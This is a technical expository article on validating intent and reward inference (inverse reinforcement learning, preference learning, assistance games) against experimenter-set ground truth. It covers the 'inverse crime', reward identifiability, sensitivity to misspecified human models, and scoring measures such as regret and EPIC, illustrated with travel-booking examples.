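# Validating intent inference when the experimenter sets the true intent

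## What intent inference is, and where the true intent in a test comes from

Intent inference means working out what a person wants from what they say or do. Search engines do it when they rank pages for a two-word query, robots when they learn a chore from a demonstration, and chatbots when they answer a loosely worded question. A person's intent covers everything they want from a request or an action, including what they leave unsaid.

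Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to plan four days in Lisbon in May, with a hotel near the centre and restaurants rated at least 3.8. The traveller hasn't said whether a stopover is acceptable, whether a child is coming, or how large the budget is. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who sets a minimum rating may still be happy with a lower-rated restaurant if the meal is less than half the price. That person can't say beforehand how low a rating they would accept, because it depends on which restaurants turn up.

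Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight travellers and nine travel agents for *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* and found everyday cases of this gap. One traveller ticked "nature" on Tripadvisor, got suggestions that did not match his idea of nature, and guessed that the site was counting beaches. A mother looking for child-friendly restaurants ruled one out after reading a review that complained about the noise. Another woman knew roughly which hotels she liked but found the idea too abstract to turn into search filters, and one man said he sometimes did not know what he was trying to ask.

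A request can also convey more than its literal content. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) begins with a customer who tells a booking agent, "I'd like the JetBlue flight." If that flight is also the expensive one, an agent that considered only the booking might conclude that the customer likes expensive flights. The wording suggests that the airline mattered more, and leaves open whether the customer would rather pay less, all else equal.

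Researchers usually make such conclusions precise by writing a person's intent as a reward function, which assigns every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person wants more. Lin and colleagues describe each flight by a list of eight features, $\phi$ (carrier, price, number of stops and so on), and each customer by eight weights, $\theta$. The reward of a flight is the weighted sum $\theta^{\top}\phi$, and inferring the customer's intent means estimating the weights.

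### Three ways of inferring a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. For the traveller, that would mean looking for weights under which each past booking was the best one available.

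People do not book holidays optimally, so the program also needs a human model: an assumed rule linking what a person wants to what the person does. The most common one is the Boltzmann rule, named after a distribution in statistical mechanics:

$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,U(c))}{\sum_{c'}\exp(\beta\,U(c'))}$$

Here $U(c)$ is the value of option $c$ to the person, the sum runs over all the options the person could have taken, and $\beta$ sets how consistently the person picks the better ones. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit the person always takes the best option (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*). For values in between, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) suggests thinking of the person as having a hidden utility for each option but perceiving it imperfectly.

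In an invented example, a direct flight is worth 2 to the traveller, a flight with a stop is worth 1, and $\beta$ is 1. The rule then predicts that the traveller books the direct flight about 73% of the time. A traveller indifferent to stops would book it 50% of the time. If a program initially assigns the two descriptions equal probability and then observes one direct booking, Bayes' rule raises the probability of "prefers direct flights" to about 59%. Five direct bookings in a row raise it to about 87%.

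The calculation depends on knowing what else the traveller could have booked. If the direct flight had sold out, the program could not infer from a booking with a stop whether the traveller minds stops. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that the same formula covers many kinds of evidence once the researcher specifies the options. When a person compares two things on a screen, the options are those two things. When a person demonstrates a task, the options are all the ways the person could have done it, which the researcher has to assume.

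Preference learning uses comparisons of that sort. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game, and asked which clip was better. People could also call the clips equal or decline to compare them. The program then fitted a reward function using the Bradley–Terry model, in which

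$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp R(A)}{\exp R(A) + \exp R(B)}$$

where $A \succ B$ means that the person prefers clip $A$, and $R(A)$ is the estimated reward added up over the clip. This is the Boltzmann rule with two options and $\beta$ equal to 1. Training adjusts the reward estimate until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues added an assumption of their own to the human model, a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people slip even when one clip is plainly better.

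The method would learn the traveller's tastes if people compared two itineraries instead of two clips, and companies use it with pairs of written answers as part of training chatbots. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic sequence. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert places this among several stages of post-training, the work that makes a language model useful after it has learned to predict text.

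In IRL and preference learning the program mostly watches or asks. An assistance game puts the person and the program to work on the same task. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a game between a human, H, and a robot, R, who both receive the reward

$$R(s, a^{H}, a^{R}; \theta)$$

where $s$ is the state of the world, $a^{H}$ and $a^{R}$ are the two players' actions, and $\theta$ stands for what the human wants. At the start, a draw from a known probability distribution fixes $\theta$ and the initial state. The human sees $\theta$ and the robot does not. Both then act, step after step, each observing what the other does.

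A robot can share a person's reward in this way without acquiring human appetites. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person wants coffee in the morning, and the robot should want the person to have coffee but not want any itself. Sharing the reward also gives the person a reason to teach the robot. A traveller who dislikes early starts might mention it while booking an afternoon flight, because the remark will help the assistant next time. Standard IRL does not account for such a remark, because it assumes that the person is only carrying out the task efficiently.

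*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents a large assistance game in a world modelled on Minecraft, the block-building video game. The program picks a goal house from a collection and shows it to the human player but not the assistant. Both players gain a point for each block that either one correctly places or removes, and lose a point for each wrong move. The assistant has to guess the house from what the human builds, so it too relies on a human model.

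### Five stand-ins for the true intent

Nobody can observe an intent directly, so a researcher checking a system's inference needs a separate answer to score it against. That answer is called the ground truth, and researchers have five main ways of getting it.

| Stand-in | The Lisbon trip | Who decides the truth | What the design fixes in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reward written in code | A program gives every possible itinerary a score | The researcher | An intent exists, covers every itinerary and never changes |
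| A language model told what to want | The model's instructions list a direct flight and a king-sized bed | The researcher | An intent exists, stays put, and the "user" knows it; it is complete only as far as the list goes |
| A person told what to want | A participant gets a card with the traveller's tastes and plays the traveller | The researcher | An intent exists, stays put, and the participant knows it; the participant's own tastes do not count |
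| A label by an outside judge | A contractor reads the traveller's message and decides what the traveller meant | The judge | An intent exists, and a stranger can recover it from the message |
| The user's own statement | The traveller says what the traveller wanted | The traveller | The traveller knows the intent, can express it, and has not changed it since making the request |

Intent is experimenter-set when the researcher chooses the ground truth rather than leaving that choice to the person or program playing the user. The researcher can do this by coding a reward, briefing a language model or briefing a participant.

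In the test by Zhang and colleagues, code makes every decision for the simulated traveller. A hidden formula gives each complete travel plan a utility. The traveller accepts any plan that meets one condition marked by the program as a deal-breaker and scores no more than 0.05 below the best plan the original request would have allowed. A language model puts each verdict into conversational English, but it has no access to the formula and cannot change the verdict. The counterpart in preference learning is a scripted teacher, a program that answers "which clip is better?" by looking up which clip earned more of a known reward.

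*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model, GPT-4o, as a simulated user who plays a traveller. Qian and colleagues wrote the traveller's preferences beforehand, along with indirect ways of expressing each one. For example, a traveller who wants direct flights might talk about keeping a tight schedule. They describe real users' intent as something that emerges and evolves in conversation, but in their test the simulated user gradually reveals a list of preferences that was complete before the first message. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), in which several simulated travellers plan a trip together, has stricter instructions. A traveller's needs, preferences and budget must come only from the supplied text, and the model playing a traveller must not add further preferences when the assistant has not asked.

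Lin and colleagues gave this role to people. They paired workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed one worker in each pair eight weights that a computer had drawn at random. That worker had to describe the best of three flights according to those weights, regardless of their own opinion of the airlines, and the partner had to book it. In later rounds the partner could guess or ask for another description, and both scored points for correct bookings. A goal given to a participant in this way is an assigned goal.

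For requests that real users have already written, researchers often use an outside label, which is another person's or a model's statement or judgement of what someone intended. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), researchers at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and asked them to do their best to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted. The researchers told them to skip prompts whose task was very unclear, so the labelled prompts over-represent requests that a stranger could understand.

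An owner label comes from the person whose intent it describes. This removes a stranger's guesswork, but the person must still know what they want and be able to express it. The travel agents Sun and colleagues interviewed had learned not to count on that. Clients often left intake forms incomplete or ignored them, and one agent instead asked new clients about memorable moments on past trips. When a client remembered a particular dinner in Paris, the agent concluded that food mattered to them.

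Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more generally to the assumptions in the table's last column. They argue that aligning a system with a person's "reward" assumes preferences that are static, complete, and independent of context and of other people. A traveller with static preferences wants the same holiday in August as in March, and one with complete preferences can rank any two itineraries. If preferences are independent of context, they are the same on a business trip and a honeymoon, and if they are independent of other people, it makes no difference who else is coming. There is also evidence that people form some preferences only when asked, in which case there may have been no finished intent for the test to recover.

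### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the extent to which repeated measurements, or different judges, agree. Validity is the extent to which a measurement captures what it is meant to measure.

Suppose the traveller who ticked "nature" sends a message asking for a hotel close to nature, and two judges both label it "wants a beach". The labelling is perfectly reliable on this message because the judges agree, but both labels are wrong because the traveller had forests in mind. Adding ten more judges who also think of beaches would raise confidence in the label without making it more accurate. The judges' agreement doesn't show that either of them is right, although if one had written "beach" and the other "forest", we would know that at least one had misread the traveller.

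The OpenAI researchers reported how often their contractors agreed with one another, which bears on reliability. Separately, they warned that the contractors had not written the prompts and so might misread what users intended. Agreement rates can't settle that concern, because it is about validity.

A coded reward is perfectly reliable because the same itinerary gets the same score every time. Its validity depends on what a researcher uses it to claim. The formula is the right answer by definition if the claim is only that a method can recover it. To claim that the method will work out what travellers want, the researcher also has to show that travellers' wants resemble the formula and that travellers act on them roughly as the simulated user does.

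### Why researchers set the intent themselves

The simplest reason is that human feedback takes time. Christiano and colleagues needed 30 minutes to 5 hours of it for each experiment with real feedback, whereas their scripted teacher replied immediately. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a set of standard tests for preference learning, calls real human input ideal but prohibitive for quickly evaluating many candidate algorithms.

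Using a program as the user also makes a test easier to repeat. A traveller who has explained the Lisbon trip to one assistant comes to the next with a clearer idea of what to ask for, whereas a program can start afresh each time. Qian and colleagues also replaced live flight and hotel searches with prepared lists so that every system would get stable results, and they could generate more than 10,000 scenarios by combining their preferences at random. Lee and colleagues change one thing about their scripted teacher at a time, making it short-sighted in one run and prone to mistakes in another, to see which faults a method can tolerate.

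An exact score is harder to get when the experimenter doesn't set the true intent. Lee and colleagues point out that researchers have no access to a human teacher's true reward function. With a scripted teacher, they can divide the reward a system earns after learning from preferences by the reward it earns when it trains directly on the true function. Zhang and colleagues can check every possible itinerary, which is more than a real traveller could review. They can then compute the share of acceptable itineraries that a revised request allows, and the share of allowed itineraries that the user would accept.

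Christiano and colleagues evaluated their method in two ways for this reason. When they knew the reward function behind the preferences, they measured the total reward the trained program earned. When they had no reward function, as when they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, they asked a person to judge the behaviour against a goal stated in ordinary language. They note that the method would be useful in practice in the cases where there is no reward function to score it by.

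## Mathematical results on what recovering a known reward can show

In a recovery test, a researcher writes down a reward function, generates behaviour from it, and checks whether an inference method can recover the function from the behaviour. Physicists similarly test methods for reconstructing an object's shape from the sound waves it scatters by using echoes computed for a shape they already know. Mathematicians call inferring causes from effects an inverse problem, and they disagree about how much these tests prove.

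### The inverse crime

In a 1992 textbook on the scattering of sound and electromagnetic waves, Colton and Kress coined the phrase "inverse crime" for using the same model to generate synthetic data and to invert them. Wirgin's *The inverse crime* (2004) quotes their advice to take the data from a program that has "no connection to the inverse solver". They warned that the inversion would otherwise be trivial.

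Suppose a physicist's equations for how waves bounce off a surface contain a mistake. If she uses them both to compute an echo and to work out the surface's shape from that echo, the mistake can cancel and she gets the right shape. The mistake would not cancel if the echo were recorded from a real object.

A recovery test in IRL commits the inverse crime when the simulated user and the inference program share a human model. Say a researcher invents a reward and programs a user who follows the Boltzmann rule. The researcher then fits a reward on the assumption that the user follows the Boltzmann rule, with the same $\beta$, the same options and the same attitude to delay. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, write the general situation as

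$$f(R_h) = g(R^*)$$

Here $R^*$ is the true reward and $g$ is the rule by which the user turns a reward into behaviour. The program assumes the rule $f$ and infers the reward $R_h$. If the researcher uses the same rule for $f$ and $g$, the true reward automatically solves the equation. If $f$ and $g$ differ, the human model is misspecified, and the program may infer a different reward.

Nobody knows $g$ for a real person. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point to observable differences between human data and data synthesised from the standard human models, so a program that applies one of those models to people will be using a rule that is wrong to some degree.

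### A wrong discount factor that passes the test

A small invented example has all of this in it. A travel site offers a customer either lounge access today (A), which is worth 1 to the customer, or a seat upgrade on a later trip (B), which is worth $r = 2$. The customer multiplies anything that comes later by a discount factor $d$, so B counts for $d \cdot r$ at the moment of choosing. Under the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$, the chance that the customer picks A is

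$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(1-d\,r))}$$

An inference program observes many such choices, assumes $d = 1$, and solves for $r$. The researcher tests it on a simulated customer with $d = 1$, then uses it on a real customer with $d = 0.4$.

| | Simulated customer | Real customer |
|---|---|---|
| True worth of B | 2 | 2 |
| Discount factor | 1 | 0.4 |
| Chance of picking A | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Worth of B that the program recovers | 2 | 0.8 |
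| Program's prediction for the next choice of the same kind | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| What the program provides once the delay is gone | B | A |
| What the customer prefers once the delay is gone | B | B |

The recovery test gives a perfect result. A check on the real customer's later choices of the same kind also gives a perfect result, because for those choices a reward of 0.8 with no discounting predicts exactly the same behaviour as a reward of 2 with heavy discounting. The error appears when the site can offer the upgrade today. The program ranks lounge access (1) above the upgrade (0.8) and gives the customer the lounge pass, although the upgrade is worth twice as much to the customer.

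More choices of the same kind would not help, because the customer's behaviour in these choices depends only on the product $d \cdot r$, which is 0.8. A program that fixes $d$ at 1 would therefore estimate $r$ as 0.8, with a margin of error of about 0.09 after 2,000 choices. If the site sometimes offered both benefits on the same day, the customer would take the lounge 27% of the time, which gives $r = 2$, and the delayed choices would then give $d = 0.4$.

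### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

In the example, the program had only one unknown number to find. Real IRL problems have many, and then even a program with the correct human model can't always recover the true reward. The abstract of Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* names "degeneracy" as a key issue, meaning that the observed behaviour is optimal for a large set of rewards. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that one of these is a reward of zero everywhere. All behaviour earns the same under that reward, so any behaviour is optimal.

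Ng and Russell assumed that the behaviour was optimal and that the reward depended only on the current state of the world. Their theorem, which Amin and Singh restate in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), uses linear constraints to describe all the rewards consistent with the behaviour. In every state, the action the person takes must be worth at least as much in the long run as each alternative. If two rewards satisfy the constraints, so does their sum, and so does ten times either one. Ng and Russell therefore added a rule of thumb that favours rewards under which the observed behaviour is most clearly better than the alternatives. The rule narrows the set, but the behaviour gives no reason to think that people's wants follow it.

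Another source of ambiguity is potential shaping. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ as follows:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor per step. Over a whole journey the additions cancel. The traveller gains $\gamma\Phi$ on arriving at a state and, one step later, pays $\Phi$ on leaving it, which after discounting is the same amount. If the journey ends in a state where $\Phi$ is zero, only $-\Phi$ of the starting point remains, and that is the same for every plan. So the ranking of plans stays as it was, although the two reward functions may look entirely different on paper. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extended this older result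 to the full set of changes that leave optimal behaviour alone.

For one common human model the set of candidates has a closed form. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, an agent earns a bonus for keeping its actions unpredictable and as a result picks better actions with higher probability, much like a Boltzmann-rational person. If $\pi_t(a \mid s)$ is the observed probability of action $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$, then, as *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out, every reward of the form

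$$r_t(s,a) = \log \pi_t(a \mid s) + \nu_t(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu_{t+1}(s')]$$

produces that behaviour. The function $\nu$ gives the long-run value of each state. Apart from being zero at the end, it can be anything, and each choice of $\nu$ gives a different reward.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) ran a recovery test in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. They computed the best behaviour for a known reward with a discount factor of 0.95, then gave the inference procedure that behaviour and a full description of how the environment works, so it did not have to estimate either from a sample. The procedure found a reward that led to almost exactly the right behaviour but was not the true reward.

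Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the researcher will use the recovered reward. Skalse and Abate prove in their 2022 paper that two rewards rank all policies (complete rules for acting) identically if and only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. The behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational person leaves only ambiguity that doesn't affect this ranking, so with unlimited data and the correct human model, the program would learn how the person ranks every policy. It couldn't learn this from a perfectly rational person, whose choices show only which option is best. A traveller who makes occasional mistakes reveals more, because they take a slightly worse flight more often than a terrible one, which shows how the bad options compare.

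Ambiguity that is harmless in one setting becomes harmful if the program uses the reward in another. The terms added by potential shaping cancel for only one discount factor, and moving reward between outcomes leaves the expected reward unchanged for only one set of probabilities. Cao and colleagues show that observing behavior under the same reward with two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity. The travel site uses the same approach when it offers its two benefits both with and without a delay.

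### Separating wants from mistakes

Those results take the human model as given. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if the program has to learn the human model too. They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is the reward and $p$ is a "planner" that turns rewards into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The program is given the person's exact behaviour $\pi$ and looks for pairs with $p(R) = \pi$.

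Any reward can be part of such a pair, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs $\pi$. A traveller who books a 6 a.m. flight may like early starts and plan well, or may hate them and plan consistently badly. Scientists usually choose between explanations by preferring the simplest one that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object, and argue that preferring the simplest pair does not lead to the right pair.

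Their proof starts from the simplest pair that fits the behaviour, whatever it is. Applying its planner to its reward gives $\pi$, and that takes very little code. A few more lines turn $\pi$ into any of three degenerate pairs:

- a planner that always outputs $\pi$, with a reward of zero;
- a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever $\pi$ does;
- a planner that grabs the smallest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing whatever $\pi$ does.

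All three are therefore about as simple as the simplest possible explanation. By the same kind of argument, reversing the signs of both a reasonable reward and its planner adds almost no complexity. In the travel example, the reversed customer values the lounge at −1 and the upgrade at −2, and tends to pick whichever they value less. That customer makes exactly the same choices as the original, with or without a delay, so varying the delay would not distinguish the two.

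The proof needs a programming language in which operations such as "reverse the sign" are short, and the authors acknowledge that someone could contrive a language in which the result fails. They also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate explanations. They argue that a full account of human bias would need a lot of detail, and they cite evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational. If the conjecture is false, a preference for simplicity might rule out the degenerate explanations, but it still would not distinguish a reasonable reward from its opposite.

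People often agree when they guess each other's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this by saying that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and argue that observation alone can't supply them. In a recovery test, the researcher supplies them by choosing a human model. If the simulated user follows the same model, the test can't reveal that the assumptions are wrong.

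### How wrong the human model can be

No human model will ever be perfect, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) show that the error in the reward can be large. They measure the gap between two rewards on a scale from 0, when the rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite order. They prove that if the assumed discount factor differs even slightly from the true one, the gap between the inferred and true rewards is not guaranteed to be below 0.5. The result covers rational, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy users in any environment where actions make a difference. The same holds if the program is slightly wrong about how the environment responds to actions.

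Potential shaping explains why. Suppose the program assumes a discount factor of 0.95 and the user's is 0.94. Adding $0.95\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to a reward makes no difference to the behaviour the program expects, so the program has no grounds for including or leaving out the addition. But

$$0.95\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[0.94\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + 0.01\,\Phi(s')$$

and for the user only the part in square brackets cancels. The remainder is a real bonus for reaching certain states. Since $\Phi$ can be as large as one likes, a value of 1,000 for Lisbon gives a bonus of 10 for going there, which could outweigh everything else the traveller cares about.

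Errors in $\beta$, by contrast, leave the ranking unchanged. In the travel example without discounting, if a customer chooses more consistently than the program assumes, with $\beta = 2$ instead of 1, the program values the upgrade at 3 instead of 2 but still ranks it first.

Skalse and Abate also consider users whose behaviour differs slightly from the model in an arbitrary way. They prove that, for any human model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, nearly opposite rewards can produce nearly identical behaviour. For example, a traveller with a faint preference for or against stopovers books direct flights about half the time in either case, so a tiny disturbance is enough to hide the difference. The result is less serious than it sounds, in part because their scale for comparing rewards ignores the strength of a preference.

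 Getting such a faint preference backwards would cost the traveller little.

A single discount factor is a simplification. Behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward $t$ steps away the weight $1/(1+kt)$. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates this with a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of $-1$, exercising one step later has a reward of $-16$, and the benefits one step after that have a reward of $30$. With $k = 1$, the plan's value before buying is $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$, so the person buys the membership. Once they have bought it, the value of exercising is $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so they don't exercise.

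Under every form of discounting except exponential, a user's judgement of which option is better can reverse as time passes, and it is unclear whether a program should serve the earlier judgement or the later one. Skalse and Abate prove that for users who discount non-exponentially, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) generally can't learn enough about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy. A researcher running a recovery test doesn't have to choose between the two judgements if the simulated user discounts exponentially.

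Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, but they begin with a negative result. They describe the reward by parameters $\theta$ and measure the gap between real and assumed behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The negative result covers any problem with a continuous range of actions, any set of recorded actions and any assumed human model. They prove that in each case there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, in every situation and for every reward, but for whom the squared error in the inferred $\theta$ is more than half the largest possible.

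Hong and colleagues describe this error as arbitrarily large, which is accurate only if the range of possible parameters is unbounded. If $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1, the theorem gives a squared error above 0.5. The person in the proof is also very odd. In the illustration, this person differs from the model only when $\theta$ is below 0.001, and then only by greatly favouring a very narrow band of actions around the one that happens to be in the data. Hong and colleagues consider such a bias unlikely in practice.

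Their positive result is an upper limit on the average error:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

The left side is the squared distance between the inferred parameters $\tilde\theta$ and the true ones $\theta^*$. The right side is the divergence between the person's real behaviour $\pi^*$ and the assumed behaviour $\tilde\pi$, averaged over the situations the person encounters. If that divergence halves, so does the limit on the squared distance.

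The result requires that only one set of parameters fits the data best, which excludes the ambiguity described earlier. It also requires the behaviour to be "strongly log-concave" in the parameters, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards by at least a fixed amount, $c$, as the parameters change. Hong and colleagues illustrate this second condition by saying that making chocolate ice cream more rewarding should never cause someone who already prefers it to switch to vanilla. They also give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

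The travel example meets both conditions if $r$ must lie between 0 and 3. The divergence is then about 0.17 and $c$ about 0.03, so the theorem limits the error in $r$ to roughly 3.3. The actual error of 1.2 is within this limit, but the limit is wider than the range of possible answers and doesn't prevent the site from providing the wrong benefit. The theorem guarantees that better human models tighten the limit, though a particular model may still be far from good enough.

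Hong and colleagues checked the relationship in simulated grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. In the grid worlds, they gave simulated users biases such as short-sightedness and found that the reward error grew less than proportionally with the gap in behaviour. For Lunar Lander, they recorded ten people playing, trained a program to imitate the pooled recordings, and treated that program as the true human policy. They then inferred the pad's position using a human model that mixed this policy with near-optimal play. The error fell as the share of the human policy increased.

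At the far end of that range, the same policy generates the data and inverts them, so a small error is expected there, given the inverse crime. The intermediate mixtures are more informative, since the error fell without sudden jumps. But they all lie on a straight line from near-optimal play to the correct model, and a researcher improving a human model by guesswork has no such line to follow.

Hong and colleagues and Skalse and Abate reach different conclusions about errors in the discount factor because they allow different rewards. Hong and colleagues prove that a small error produces only a small gap in behaviour, and so a limited error in the reward, while Skalse and Abate prove that any error can make the inferred reward badly wrong. Skalse and Abate's proof needs pairs of rewards that differ by a large amount of potential shaping, and a set of rewards with one unknown, such as the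 position of a landing pad, contains no such pairs. They agree that restricting the possible rewards might avoid their result, as long as the true reward remains among them. A researcher who writes the landing game can ensure this, but someone inferring a traveller's wishes would have to show that a short list of features covers them.

### Scores that use the known reward

A researcher who knows the true reward can score an inference against it in several ways. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, reviewed the scores that robotics researchers use and found two main types. They assume that a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the eight flight features in Lin and colleagues' booking task.

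Scores in the first family compare the weights. The most common, which they call alignment, is the cosine of the angle between the estimated weights $w'$ and the true weights $w$:

$$\alpha(w', w) = \frac{w' \cdot w}{\lVert w' \rVert\,\lVert w \rVert}$$

It equals 1 when the two sets of weights are in the same proportions. Scores in the second family compare the results. Regret is the reward the user loses because the system planned with the estimated weights:

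$$\text{regret} = R(T_w, w) - R(T_{w'}, w)$$

where $T_w$ is the best plan for the true weights, $T_{w'}$ is the best plan for the estimated ones, and the true weights judge both.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora's first example is a robot that drives to a goal and can't turn on the spot. The user cares equally about a short path and a smooth one, so the true weights are (0.5, 0.5). One estimate, (0.4, 0.6), favours smoothness, and another, (0.6, 0.4), favours short paths. Both have an alignment of 0.98 with the true weights. On the first route, the smooth estimate has a regret of 0.08 and the short-path estimate 0.52. When they moved the goal, the weights and alignment scores stayed the same, but the smooth estimate's regret rose to 0.17 and the short-path estimate's fell to zero.

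They also prove that the user's loss can be arbitrarily large however close the alignment is to 1, unless it is perfect. To illustrate with invented numbers, let the true weights be (0.5, 0.5) and the estimate (0.51, 0.49), for an alignment of 0.9998. Plan X scores 10,000 on the first feature and −10,000 on the second, and plan Y scores 190 on both. Under the true weights, X is worth 0 and Y is worth 190. Under the estimate, X is worth 200 and Y is worth 190, so the system picks X. Larger feature values would make the loss larger. In a real application the features may have natural limits, which would also limit the loss.

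Regret avoids this problem because it measures the loss directly, but only for the situation in which the researcher computes it. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that an estimate can earn nearly all the available reward in training yet have no guarantee of earning more than zero in some other situation. In the travel site example, the delayed upgrade is worth only 0.8 to the real customer, so providing the lounge pass is correct and the regret is zero. Without the delay, the regret is 1, half of the reward the customer could have had.

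An estimate can also score poorly and still produce good behaviour. When a robot has only a few sensible paths to choose from, a wide range of weights leads to the same path. In some of Wilde and Alonso-Mora's driving and navigation problems, most estimates with an alignment above 0.5 earned close to the maximum reward.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora tested how common such mismatches are by drawing random weights for three robot tasks, treating some as true and others as estimates, and correlating the scores. The average correlation between alignment and reward was between 0.41 and 0.45. The average correlation between reward in training and reward in a new situation was 0.44 for navigation, 0.48 for driving and 0.80 for a robot arm serving drinks. The experiments involved no learning, and a real method's estimates might produce fewer mismatches than random ones. Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest testing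 each estimate in several situations, perhaps chosen to be as difficult as possible.

A third kind of score compares two reward functions directly, without working out a plan for either. Gleave and colleagues introduced the best-known one, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), in 2021. The first step removes potential shaping by converting each reward into a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

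The capital letters are states and actions drawn at random from distributions that the researcher chooses. The second step calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, and converts it into a distance:

$$D_{\mathrm{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 when the rewards differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 when they are exact opposites.

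A correlation averages over all the options, but a system that acts on an estimated reward chooses the option with the highest estimate. Suppose 100 hotels are truly worth 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99 to a traveller, and the estimate is exactly right except that it puts the worst hotel at 100. For a one-off choice with every hotel counted equally, the correlation is 0.94 and the EPIC distance is about 0.17, which looks like a good match. But the system books the worst hotel because it has the highest estimate. With 1,000 hotels and the same kind of mistake, the distance falls to about 0.05 and the system still books the worst one.

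EPIC also depends on which transitions the researcher includes. If many of them could never happen, two rewards can seem similar because they agree about those, even if they disagree about transitions that can happen. Skalse and Abate prefer a distance called STARC, which uses the environment's actual probabilities and equals zero only when two rewards rank all policies identically. This solves the problem of impossible transitions but not the hotel problem, where a STARC distance is also about 0.17, because the distance can be small even when one option is badly overrated.

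### What recovery tests are good for

Wirgin thinks Colton and Kress were too harsh. He imagines locating a flat mirror from the wave it reflects, using the same exact equation to generate the data and to invert them. The equation has infinitely many solutions, spaced at regular intervals, and only one is the mirror's true position, although Colton and Kress's account implies that the answer should come out trivially. Using the same equation for both steps therefore revealed an ambiguity that would also affect real measurements. It also suggested measuring at two frequencies, because only the true position solves the equation for both. Cao and colleagues' test likewise revealed an ambiguity in IRL and suggested a remedy.

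Wirgin also gives a case in which the two models have no connection. The data come from a quadratic equation, but the inversion assumes a linear one. The answer is unique but wrong, and its relative error grows with the size of the neglected quadratic term. A researcher who saw only that failure could not tell whether the inversion method was faulty or the models were mismatched. Using matching models rules out mismatch as the cause.

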